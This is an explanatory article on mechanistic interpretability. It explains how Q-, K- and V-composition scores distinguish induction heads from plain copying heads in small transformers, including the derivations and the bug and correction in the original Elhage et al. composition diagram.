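# Composition scores as evidence that an attention head performs induction rather than plain copying

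## How does an induction head differ from a head that only copies?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues first described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), while using the weights of very small transformers to work out what those models compute.

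An induction head normally depends on another head in an earlier layer. A composition score, calculated from the weights of the two heads, measures how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes. Researchers take a high score as evidence that the later head performs induction. They need this evidence because many heads copy words from earlier in a text without performing induction, and the two kinds of head can be hard to tell apart on ordinary text.

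### The parts of an attention head

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. To compute the logits, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which is a representation of that token, and every layer reads from the vector and adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. What an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

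The residual stream is much wider than any single head. In the typical model that Elhage and colleagues studied, each layer had 12 heads, and each head worked with 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Two heads can therefore use separate parts of the stream and never interact. One can read what the other wrote only if training has aligned their weights to some degree.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At the current position the head multiplies the residual vector by its query weights, which gives a query. At that position and every earlier one it multiplies the vector by its key weights, which gives a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so attention is a weighted choice among positions, and to "attend" to a position is to give it a large weight. The query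 and key weights only ever act together, so one can merge them into a single QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual vectors at the two positions. The value and output weights merge in the same way into the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes. Its output at position $i$ is the sum of $W_{OV}\, x_j$ over all positions $j$, each multiplied by its attention weight.

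A head's QK matrix determines where it takes information from, and its OV matrix determines what information it passes on. Elhage and colleagues could study the two separately by recording a head's attention weights on one run and holding them fixed on a second, so that the rest of the head's computation was linear. Copying is a property of the OV matrix, but induction also requires a certain kind of QK behaviour.

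### One repeated sequence, step by step

When a model must predict the token after [A][B] … [A], where the ellipsis stands for other tokens, B is a good guess because it followed A earlier.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At B's position it attends to A, and its OV matrix writes a version of A's identity into the residual stream there. This goes into different dimensions from those that hold B's identity, so the position now encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

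In the second layer, the induction head acts at the second A. Its query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come almost entirely from the "came just before" marks rather than from the tokens themselves, so the query for A matches the key at B's position, and most of the attention goes there. The OV matrix then reads B from that position and raises its logit. If the text has no earlier A, the head attends to a special start token and adds almost nothing.

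The same steps fit in one expression. If $e_A$ is the embedding of A, the previous-token head adds $W_{OV}^{prev}\, e_A$ at B's position, and the induction head's score from the second A to B then contains the term

$$e_A^T \; W_{QK}^{ind}\, W_{OV}^{prev} \; e_A$$

The product in the middle compares the current token with the token before the attended position. For induction, it must give large positive values when the two tokens match. A composition score measures the size of a product like this one.

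One head in an ordinary transformer cannot manage this alone. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the reason: an attention score depends only on what the residual stream holds at the two positions, and without an earlier head B's position holds nothing about the token before it. (A modified architecture that blends each key with its neighbour's gets around the problem.)

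Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with that paper, tested the account fairly directly in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced the attention of individual heads with idealised versions and measured how much this reversed the increase in loss from deleting each head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the first-layer head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple account is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head, but it misses about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes even when the rule includes two-token matches.

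Two heads can also produce the same behaviour in a second way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of it in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that adds position information to the residual stream. The earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions, and the induction head shifts those positions forward by one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, which have more layers and also MLPs, the non-attention layers that Elhage and colleagues left out of their small models.

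### What a plain copying head does with the same text

The heads in a one-layer transformer have no earlier heads to draw on. Elhage and colleagues show that each one amounts to a large table of "skip-trigrams", which are patterns of three tokens. A source token appears somewhere earlier in the text, a destination token is the current one, and the head changes the probability of some output token. In one of their examples, "Israel" appears earlier and "K" is the current token, so the head raises the probability of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

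Most of the heads examined did a large amount of copying. The OV matrix raised the probability of whatever token the head attended to, and the QK matrix directed attention to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. Given [A][B] … [A], such a head may well predict B if B often follows A in the training data, regardless of the order of the earlier text. For example, if "Obama" appears early in a text after the word "President" and the current token is "Barack", a plain copying head attends to "Obama" just as it would if "Barack" had come before it. An induction head attends to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it has no match at "Obama".

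Induction heads have the advantage with unfamiliar words. Quanta Magazine (2022) illustrates this with a "Doctor Gigamuru". No model has learned from its training data that "Gigamuru" tends to follow "Doctor", so a one-layer model will not produce the name, whereas an induction head needs only one earlier occurrence of the pair. Induction can also cause mistakes. Olsson and colleagues found that a model predicted the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter* less well after its induction heads formed, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

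Plain copying heads have a different characteristic error because their tables store the link from source to destination separately from the link from source to output. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found this kind of error.

The distinction between the two kinds of head is not entirely clear. Tokenizers often encode a name as one token when a space precedes it (" Ralph") but split it when there is no space ("R", "alph"). Some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This resembles completing a pattern from context, but the head learned the link between these particular tokens in training and would not do the same for arbitrary tokens.

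### The copying score

Researchers measure copying by multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. The unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, so the product is a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so it has to be summarized.

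Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of this table is a combination of tokens for which the head's effect on the logits is the same combination again, multiplied by a factor, the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue roughly means a group of tokens that raise one another's probability, such as the different capitalisations of one word. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values:

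$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The eigenvalue-based copying score runs from −1 to 1. A random matrix should score near zero, since it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with a direct inspection of the weights.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledges that the copying score is imperfect. A matrix with only positive eigenvalues copies on average, but if its eigenvectors are not perpendicular, it can still lower the logit of some token that the head attends to. For example, suppose that in a vocabulary of two tokens, attending to the first changes the two logits by +4 and −2, and attending to the second changes them by +3 and −1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is a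 perfect 1, yet attending to the second token makes that token less likely.

Some heads copy information other than tokens. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) likewise distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, though a few heads in each model appear to do both.

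Olsson and colleagues added a version of the copying score that doesn't use eigenvalues. They ran the model on 25 random tokens, converted the head's output into logits, kept only the increases above the average, and measured the share of those increases that went to the token the head attended to. The two versions agreed well in small attention-only models. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that helps translate between English, French and German. It scores just 0.20 on copying but still meets their definition of an induction head.

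Even a flawless copying score could not separate induction heads from plain copying heads, because both copy. An induction head's last step is to raise the logit of the token it attends to, so a good induction head should get a high copying score, and so should a good plain copying head.

### The prefix-matching score

The other standard measure, the prefix-matching score, is based on attention. To compute it, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and repeated the sequence four times after a start token. They measured how much attention the head gives from each repeated token to the positions just after that token's earlier occurrences, then averaged the results over ten such sequences. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a closely related score, which is 1 for an ideal head.

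The randomness matters because, in ordinary text, a head that attends to plausible next words will often attend to the same token as an induction head. Among random tokens, no word is a plausible successor to any other, so only the order of the earlier text can guide attention. The resulting pattern is easy to recognise. In a small model trained for *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), on sequences of K tokens followed by a repeat, the second-layer heads attend K − 1 places back during the repeat, while the first-layer heads attend one place back throughout.

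A high prefix-matching score is not enough to make a head an induction head. The translation head scored 0.85 on prefix matching, and a head in the same model that copies text literally scored 0.75, with 0.89 on copying. But in models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right place but make the token there less likely. Their definition of an induction head therefore requires both prefix matching and copying. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a related type, the copy-suppression head, which can lower the logit of almost any token it attends to.

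*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines heads in a production model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and also locates the difference between induction and other copying in the QK side. One head performs a loose form of induction on rhyme. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the sounds match, and its OV side copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Another head helps the model pick answers to multiple-choice questions. Its OV side also copies whatever it attends to, but its QK side matches content that the model has marked as relevant, without comparing what came before. Someone who looked only at the OV matrices could easily mistake the two for the same kind of head.

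The prefix-matching score measures where attention lands on artificial text but does not show how the head directs it there. Olsson and colleagues chose a definition based on behaviour partly because analysing the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. To establish the two-step mechanism, researchers have to find out how information about the preceding token gets into the keys. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier attention head has to move it there, so researchers search the weights for a link between a suspected induction head and a previous-token head.

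## What do the K-, Q- and V-composition scores measure?

A second-layer attention head computes its query, keys and values from the residual stream, so each of them can include a first-layer head's output. Researchers call this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether that output feeds the query, key or value.

Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, illustrates the three kinds of composition with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in". In Q-composition, an earlier component may detect that "located" comes just before "in", so that the query at "in" matches positions that represent a place. In K-composition, an earlier component may mark "Tower" as the last token of a name, which makes its position easier for later tokens to match. In V-composition, if the position of "Tower" already holds the fact that the tower is in Paris, a later head can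 move that fact to "in".

Nanda adds that, in a loose sense, everything composes with everything, because each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. A composition score therefore has to isolate one of those outputs.

### Where the three products come from

Elhage and colleagues found the relevant products by multiplying out the later head's attention score. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) gives the full derivation. The derivation ignores MLPs and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before each layer uses it.

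Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$. A first-layer head $h$ gives position $k$ the attention weight $a^h_{ik}$, so it adds

$$o^h_i = W_{OV}^h \sum_k a^h_{ik}\, e_k$$

to the stream at position $i$. A second-layer head therefore reads $x_i = e_i + \sum_h o^h_i$. Its attention score from $i$ to $j$ is $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, where matrices without a superscript belong to the second-layer head. Multiplying out gives

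$$e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; \sum_h e_i^T W_{QK}\, o^h_j \;+\; \sum_h (o^h_i)^T W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; \sum_{g,h} (o^g_i)^T W_{QK}\, o^h_j$$

The term $e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$ compares the two tokens directly, and a head in a one-layer model has nothing else to work with. K-composition is the sum in which a first-layer output appears at position $j$, on the key side. For a single first-layer head it equals

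$$e_i^T \; W_{QK} W_{OV}^h \; \sum_k a^h_{jk}\, e_k$$

so the product that matters is $W_{QK} W_{OV}^h$.

In Q-composition the first-layer output appears on the query side, and the matrix between the embeddings is $(W_{OV}^h)^T W_{QK}$. Transposing a matrix only rearranges its entries, so the score is the same for $W_{QK}^T W_{OV}^h$, which has the later head's matrix on the left, as in K-composition. This product expands to $W_K^T W_Q W_O^h W_V^h$, in which the later head's query weights act directly on what the earlier head writes. In the K-composition product, $W_{QK} W_{OV}^h = W_Q^T W_K W_O^h W_V^h$, the later head's key weights act on it instead.

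V-composition does not appear in the attention score at all. It comes from the later head's output, $W_{OV} \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j$. The part of this output that passes through the first-layer head $h$ is

$$W_{OV} W_{OV}^h \; \sum_j a_{ij} \sum_k a^h_{jk}\, e_k$$

and the product is $W_{OV} W_{OV}^h$.

Each route is a separate term, so researchers can remove one and keep the others. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) does this in a two-layer model whose task is to pick the right name, such as "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The products also exist for heads many layers apart.

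### From a product to a score

Write $A$ for the earlier head's OV matrix and $B$ for the later head's matrix, which is $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, $W_{QK}^T$ for Q-composition and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The composition score is

$$C(B, A) = \frac{\|BA\|}{\|B\|\,\|A\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The division removes overall scale: doubling every entry of $A$ doubles the top and the bottom alike.

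Singular values make the ratio easier to interpret. Any matrix takes a set of perpendicular input directions to a set of perpendicular output directions and stretches each one by a factor, its singular value. Suppose $A$ writes along the unit vectors $u_j$ with singular values $\sigma_j$, and $B$ reads along the unit vectors $v_i$ with singular values $\tau_i$. As Yamagiwa and colleagues show, the square of the score is then

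$$C(B,A)^2 = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \tau_i^2\, \sigma_j^2\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2}{\left(\sum_i \tau_i^2\right)\left(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\right)}$$

The dot product $v_i \cdot u_j$ is the cosine of the angle between a direction that the later head reads and one that the earlier head writes. The squared score is thus an average of squared cosines over all such pairs, with more weight on pairs with larger singular values. A squared cosine lies between 0 and 1, so the score does too.

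The composition score is 0 if everything the earlier head writes is perpendicular to everything the later head reads. It is 1 only if every pair of directions with non-zero weight is parallel. Because the directions within each head are perpendicular to one another, this can happen only if each matrix has a single non-zero singular value. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, only 64 of the 64 × 64 pairs line up, so the squared score is 1/64 and the score is 0.125. A score of 0.125 can therefore mean complete overlap, so these scores are not percentages of overlap.

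The case with a single direction per head is worth working through. Let the earlier head read along $r$ and write along $u$, and let the later head read along $v$ and write along $s$, all of them unit vectors. Then $A = \sigma\, u r^T$ and $B = \tau\, s v^T$, and

$$BA = \sigma\tau\,(v \cdot u)\; s r^T$$

The matrix $s r^T$ has norm 1, so $\|BA\| = \sigma\tau\,|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$. Dividing by $\|B\|\,\|A\| = \sigma\tau$ gives a score of $|\cos\theta|$. Two heads score 1 if these directions coincide, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at a right angle.

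At 180 degrees the score is 1 again, because it does not depend on the sign of the product. The sign matters a great deal for induction, since reversing it would steer attention away from matching tokens.

The directions $r$ and $s$ have also dropped out, and they don't appear in the general formula either. The score depends on where the earlier head writes and where the later head reads, but not on which information the earlier head reads from its input. If we rotated the earlier head's input directions so that it wrote the mark for "Mr" after attending to "Mrs", the score would stay the same, but the later head would match the wrong tokens.

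The norm can also be read as an average. If the inputs $x$ are spread evenly in all directions, with an average square of 1 along each, then $\|BA\|^2$ is the average of $\|BAx\|^2$, the squared size of the output after applying both matrices. For K- and Q-composition, we can also average over evenly spread vectors on the other side of the attention score. The norm is then the typical size (the root mean square) of the composed term's contribution to the score. Real residual vectors are not spread evenly, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, so a product can be large along directions that the model rarely uses.

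### K-composition moves the key by one token

A previous-token head puts nearly all its attention from position $j$ on $j-1$, so the K-composition term reduces to $e_i^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{prev}\, e_{j-1}$, which is the matching term of the basic induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues call this one-token shift of the key the central trick of induction heads.

The sum with first-layer outputs on both sides has no composition score, but models can use it for more elaborate matching. In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token. They presume this head lets an induction head compare the token at $i-1$ with the token at $j-2$, and so match on a longer stretch of text.

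A clearer case comes from masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. At a hidden position the current token is unknown, so its embedding cannot supply the query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) broke the attention scores of induction heads in such a model into contributions from each part of the residual stream. In the heads that match on the preceding token, the largest contribution came from a first-layer previous-token head, both at the hidden position and at the position of the answer. These heads compare the token before the hidden position with the token before the candidate answer. Other heads do the same with the following token. This kind of induction needs Q- and K-composition together, whereas in a left-to-right model the current token is known and induction mainly needs K-composition.

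### Q-composition can copy and shift a position

The position-based form of induction works through the query and needs no previous-token head. GPT-2 shows signs of it. Nanda calls this pointer arithmetic, after the programming practice of storing the address of data and calculating with it.

Suppose the first "Mrs" is at position 10, "Dursley" at 11 and the current "Mrs" at 50. A first-layer duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, looks from position 50 to position 10. It copies the position embedding, the vector that represents "position 10", to position 50 rather than the token's identity. The second-layer head turns "10" into "11" when forming its query, which then matches the position embedding at "Dursley". The head then copies "Dursley" as any induction head does.

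Adding one to a position is a linear operation if the embeddings are built from sine waves. Position $n$ then appears as pairs of the form $(\cos \omega n, \sin \omega n)$, and rotating a pair by the angle $\omega$ gives the pair for $n+1$. The dot product of the rotated pair with the pair for position $m$ is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(m - n - 1)\big)$$

which reaches its maximum at $m = n+1$. It reaches it again after every full turn, so the head has to combine several frequencies to single out one position. The rotation itself can be part of the QK matrix.

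In a set of exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which Elhage and colleagues published their framework, readers build this circuit by hand. The duplicate-token head is awkward to build because a token matches itself at least as well as it matches any earlier copy, so the head must also avoid attending to the current position. In the exercise, its queries and keys have eight dimensions, four for matching the token and four for avoiding the current position.

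*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, which recasts a model of human memory as a Q-composition induction head, sets the two routes side by side according to what serves as query, key and value:

| | Induction by K-composition | Induction by Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
| It finds its target by | Position | Token identity |
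| It copies | The previous token's identity | The position of the earlier copy |
| It writes this at | The token to be copied later | The current token |
| Later head's query | The current token's identity | The copied position, moved on by one |
| Later head's key | The previous token's identity | The attended token's own position |

The Q-composition route works only if position information is in the residual stream, as it is in GPT-2, because a head's value weights must read it from there. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position embeddings only when computing queries and keys. Rotary attention, which rotates queries and keys according to position, also keeps position information out of the stream. Heads in these models can attend by position but have no position vector to copy.

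A model might still work out positions. A token at position $t$ can attend to exactly $t$ positions, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each a weight of $1/t$, which reveals the position. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses a theorem that one transformer block can recover absolute positions in this setting and write them into the stream to construct a three-layer induction circuit with no positional encoding. The circuit uses the recovered positions to make a previous-token head. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* mentions that a Q-composition circuit could be built on recovered positions, but its author knew of no evidence that trained models contain one.

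Q-composition induction heads seem to form less easily even where positions are available, according to *Induction heads*. Nanda observes that models with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, have more trouble forming induction heads of any kind, and guesses that the two routes compete during training, weakening the signal to learn either.

A head in GPT-2 could perform induction and still have a low K-composition score with every previous-token head. It would instead compose with a duplicate-token head, and the Q-composition score would measure that connection.

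### V-composition makes virtual heads

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the earlier head, $h$, moves information from position $k$ to position $j$, and the later head, whose attention is unchanged, moves it on from $j$ to $i$. The pair behaves like one additional head with attention weights $\sum_j a_{ij}\, a^h_{jk}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV} W_{OV}^h$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

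Two previous-token heads in successive layers, for example, form a virtual head that looks two tokens back. In another exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, each of the two heads can carry four dimensions. The earlier head copies four dimensions of the previous token, and the later head copies three more and uses its last dimension to copy something the earlier head wrote. Seven of the eight dimensions then carry information from the previous token, and one carries information from the token before that. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, perhaps because a virtual head can copy that information without using all of a real head's capacity.

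There are also many virtual heads. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs of a head in an earlier layer and a head in a later one, and each pair is a potential virtual head. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads suit small tasks, such as passing on whether a text is in the past or present tense, for which a real head would be larger than necessary.

The basic induction circuit does not need V-composition. The induction head has to copy "Dursley", and the token's own embedding already identifies it at that position. The previous-token head wrote "Mrs" there. If the induction head's value weights also read that information, the head could wrongly raise the probability of "Mrs". A clean induction head should therefore read its previous-token head strongly through its keys and weakly through its values.

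Low V-composition scores for every pair of heads would not prove that virtual heads are unimportant, since many small effects can add up. Elhage and colleagues checked this in their two-layer model by running it several times with all attention weights frozen at their original values. In one run, they let each head read only the token embeddings and saved its output. In the next, they added the saved outputs to the residual stream and measured the loss with every individual head contributing but no virtual heads. They then repeated the step with the new head outputs, which included the virtual heads, and the loss improved only slightly. Because the attention weights were fixed, the test measured only V-composition and did not show how much the model depends on Q- and K-composition.

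## What did the first published scores show, and what did the correction change?

Elhage and colleagues published the first composition scores in 2021, in a diagram of one small transformer. They went on to explain the heads that stood out in it as induction heads. The diagram contained an error because their software had calculated a different quantity from the one they described. Their later correction kept the main connection but added others that the original diagram did not show.

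### The original diagram

The model had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. With 12 heads per layer, the typical number in these experiments, there are 144 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. Each pair has a Q-, a K- and a V-composition score, for a total of 432. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes from each score and plotted the differences as connections between the layers.

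After the correction, the only significant scores were for K-composition, and all of them involved the same first-layer head. That head attended mainly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two places back. The second-layer heads that read from it were the induction heads. Most other heads looked like independent skip-trigram heads, so the model resembled a one-layer model with more heads, plus induction. Elhage and colleagues speculated that a couple of induction heads help a small model more than the skip-trigram heads they displace, and that other kinds of composition do not.

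This result was convenient for telling induction heads from plain copying heads. A second-layer head that copies is a candidate for induction if it reads strongly from the previous-token head, but if it reads from no first-layer head, it can only work as a head in a one-layer model does. Ruling out induction this way, however, requires trusting the low scores as well as the high ones.

Elhage and colleagues thought that small two-layer models often, but not always, have this simple structure. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives K-composition scores for another two-layer model, which has two previous-token heads and two induction heads, so the induction heads in a model do not always share a single source.

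### A product in the wrong order

The K-composition score requires the Frobenius norm of $W_{QK} W_{OV}^h$, where $h$ marks the first-layer head. Written out, this is a chain of four factors:

$$W_Q^T\, W_K\, W_O^h\, W_V^h$$

The full product is a 768 × 768 matrix, although each head works with only 64 dimensions. To save time, the library moved factors from one end of such a product to the other. Moving $W_Q^T$ to the back shrinks the product to 64 × 64.

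For some calculations this is harmless. The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues, is the same for $AB$ as for $BA$, and the two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The Frobenius norm, however, depends on the singular values, and these can change with the order. A very small example is enough to see it:

$$a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad ab = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad ba = 0$$

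Both products have a trace of 0, but $ab$ has a Frobenius norm of 1 and $ba$ has a norm of 0.

Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the authors, explained the mistake in the correction. The library treated the norm as if the rule for traces applied to it, possibly because the implementer had carried the rule for eigenvalues over to singular values. The intended quantity was

$$\|W_Q^T\, W_K\, W_O^h\, W_V^h\|$$

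and the library computed one of these instead:

$$\|W_K\, W_O^h\, W_V^h\, W_Q^T\| \quad \text{or} \quad \|W_V^h\, W_Q^T\, W_K\, W_O^h\|$$

There is a correct way to save the same work. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, first writes the squared norm as a trace and only then moves the factors around, which is allowed inside a trace. In the notation used here, with $X = W_K W_O^h$, the result is

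$$\|W_Q^T\, X\, W_V^h\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(X^T\, (W_Q W_Q^T)\, X\, (W_V^h W_V^{hT})\right)$$

Every matrix inside the trace is 64 by 64, and the answer is exact. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the largest calculation for each pair takes 1/144 as much computation as multiplying the full matrices.

### What the library measured instead

Wang's formula also helps explain what went wrong. The product $W_K W_O^h$, which compares the directions that the induction head's keys read with the directions that the earlier head writes, appears in both the intended and the computed quantity. But in the intended quantity, the query weights and the earlier head's value weights each appear only with their own transposes, so that quantity does not depend on whether the query reads the same information as the earlier head.

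Both versions that the library computed multiply the value weights directly by the query weights, as $W_V^h W_Q^T$. This product compares the directions that the earlier head reads with those that the later head's query reads. If the two sets are perpendicular, the product and the whole result are zero, however strongly the keys read the earlier head's output.

The difference is easiest to follow when each head uses a single direction. Let the earlier head read along $r$ and write along $u$, and let the later head's keys read along $v$ and its queries along $s$, all of them unit vectors. After division by the norms of the two heads' matrices, the intended and computed quantities are

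$$|v \cdot u| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |v \cdot u|\;|r \cdot s|$$

If $u$ and $v$ coincide, the keys read exactly what the earlier head writes, and the intended score is 1 whatever the query reads. The computed quantity is also 1 if the query and the earlier head read the same direction, but it falls to 0.5 if the directions they read are 60 degrees apart. For two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional stream, it would typically be about 0.04.

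For an induction head to work, $r$ and $s$ must agree, because its query can reliably match the previous-token head's mark across tokens only if both come from the same features of the embedding. The computed quantity is therefore large for an induction circuit and small for most other pairs of heads.

Olah's correction describes the score as the extent to which the query is built from the subspace that the previous-token head "moved data into". Strictly, the formula compares the query with the subspace the data came from, and the subspace the data was moved into enters through the keys.

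The mistaken score was in one respect better evidence of induction than the correct one, because it took account of what the earlier head reads. It was much worse as a survey of composition. In the V-composition scores, the same error introduced a comparison between what the earlier head reads and what the later head writes, which V-composition does not require. A pair of heads that moved information from one subspace to another could have composed strongly and still been almost invisible in the diagram. In the Q-composition scores, the error introduced a comparison between the earlier head's values and the later head's keys, which Q-composition does not require either. The claims that the model had no significant Q- or V-composition were therefore the least secure part of the original reading.

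### The corrected figure

According to the correction, the bug affected only this diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also compose with a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

Olah connected this to the more elaborate circuits that the 2021 paper had described in other two-layer models, where an induction head seems to match on more than one token. Later intervention experiments on the heads also found such matching. If a head compares recent context at both positions, both its query and its key have to read what the earlier head writes. The query need not read the directions that the earlier head reads, which may be why the faulty calculation missed the connection, though the correction does not discuss this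 possibility.

In an online discussion, Olah said that the bug had led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in this model, but did not think they had misunderstood induction heads in general. The team had chosen the model because it seemed to be the simplest case of composition they could find, and they had always believed that induction heads could match longer patterns.

The 2021 paper supports Olah on that last point, since it calls K-composition with a previous-token head the minimal way to build an induction head and mentions matching longer sequences. But it wrongly said that this model had significant composition with only one first-layer head. A reader who relied on the diagram would have concluded that two of the induction heads used a simpler mechanism than they probably did.

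Olah also remarked that the paper had introduced induction heads as a kind of copying head, so it would not be surprising if they did some general copying too. On this view, a composition score cannot separate copying heads from induction heads. At most, it indicates that a copying head has an additional mechanism that determines where it attends.

### Attention on repeated random tokens

Elhage and colleagues based the induction account on attention patterns as well as the diagram. After finding the connected heads, they examined where those heads attended in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They multiplied each attention weight by the size of the value vector at the attended position, because heads often attend to a default token from which they copy almost nothing. The connected heads often attended to earlier occurrences of the token that came next.

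Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that testing the heads on one famous paragraph could not establish much. They then tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, which is strong evidence against plain copying. The bug does not affect this result, because attention weights come from running the model, not from composition scores.

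The attention patterns did not show how the heads found those positions, however. Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who looked at attention without considering K-composition would completely misunderstand the previous-token head's role. They suspected that gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change to each input would alter the output, could fail too. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the key hardly changes that attention. These methods could therefore attribute little of the output to the token before the attended one, even though the match depends on it.

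### The signs of the eigenvalues

To test the mechanism itself, Elhage and colleagues returned to the weights. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes on the paper, lists the two conditions that the theory sets for an induction head. Its OV matrix must copy, and the QK term that passes through the previous-token head must match a token with itself. That term, taken from token to token, is

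$$W_E^T\; W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{prev}\; W_E$$

where $W_E$ holds the embeddings of all the tokens.

Elhage and colleagues measured both conditions with the eigenvalue statistic they had used for copying. They plotted each head with its QK value on one axis and its OV value on the other. All the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both sets of eigenvalues are positive.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledges that its evidence could look circular, because it first picked out the induction heads by their large K-composition and then presented the positive eigenvalues of the K-composition term as confirmation. It replies that a large term need not be positive. For example, reversing the sign of a head's query weights leaves all its composition scores unchanged but turns every positive eigenvalue of the composed term negative. The K-composition score also does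 not involve the induction heads' own OV matrices, so picking heads by that score gave no reason to expect those matrices to copy.

The bug makes the objection somewhat stronger than it first appeared. Elhage and colleagues had in fact picked the heads by the faulty quantity, which is closely related to the eigenvalues. In the case with one direction per head, and leaving the embeddings aside, the composed matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue. Divided by the norms, it is

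$$(v \cdot u)\,(r \cdot s)$$

and the faulty quantity is exactly its absolute value. So the selection already favoured terms with large eigenvalues, which the intended score would not have done to the same degree. It still had no influence on their sign, and the reply holds.

Elhage and colleagues were not confident that the eigenvalue test was the best way to detect matching, and a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still treat some tokens the wrong way. Positive eigenvalues can also appear without induction, contrary to what *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* concludes, because the composed matrix contains no information about where the first-layer head attends. If that head attended to the current token instead of the previous one, the same matrix would direct the later head to earlier copies of the current token rather than to the tokens that followed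 them. Evidence for induction must therefore also include the first-layer head's attention pattern, which Elhage and colleagues had observed separately.

Several of the same researchers later built this condition into the test. They calculated the composed matrix for every earlier head, weighted each matrix by how consistently that head attends one token back, and took the trace of the weighted sum. In small attention-only models, the result agreed well with the prefix-matching score.

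### Removing the virtual heads

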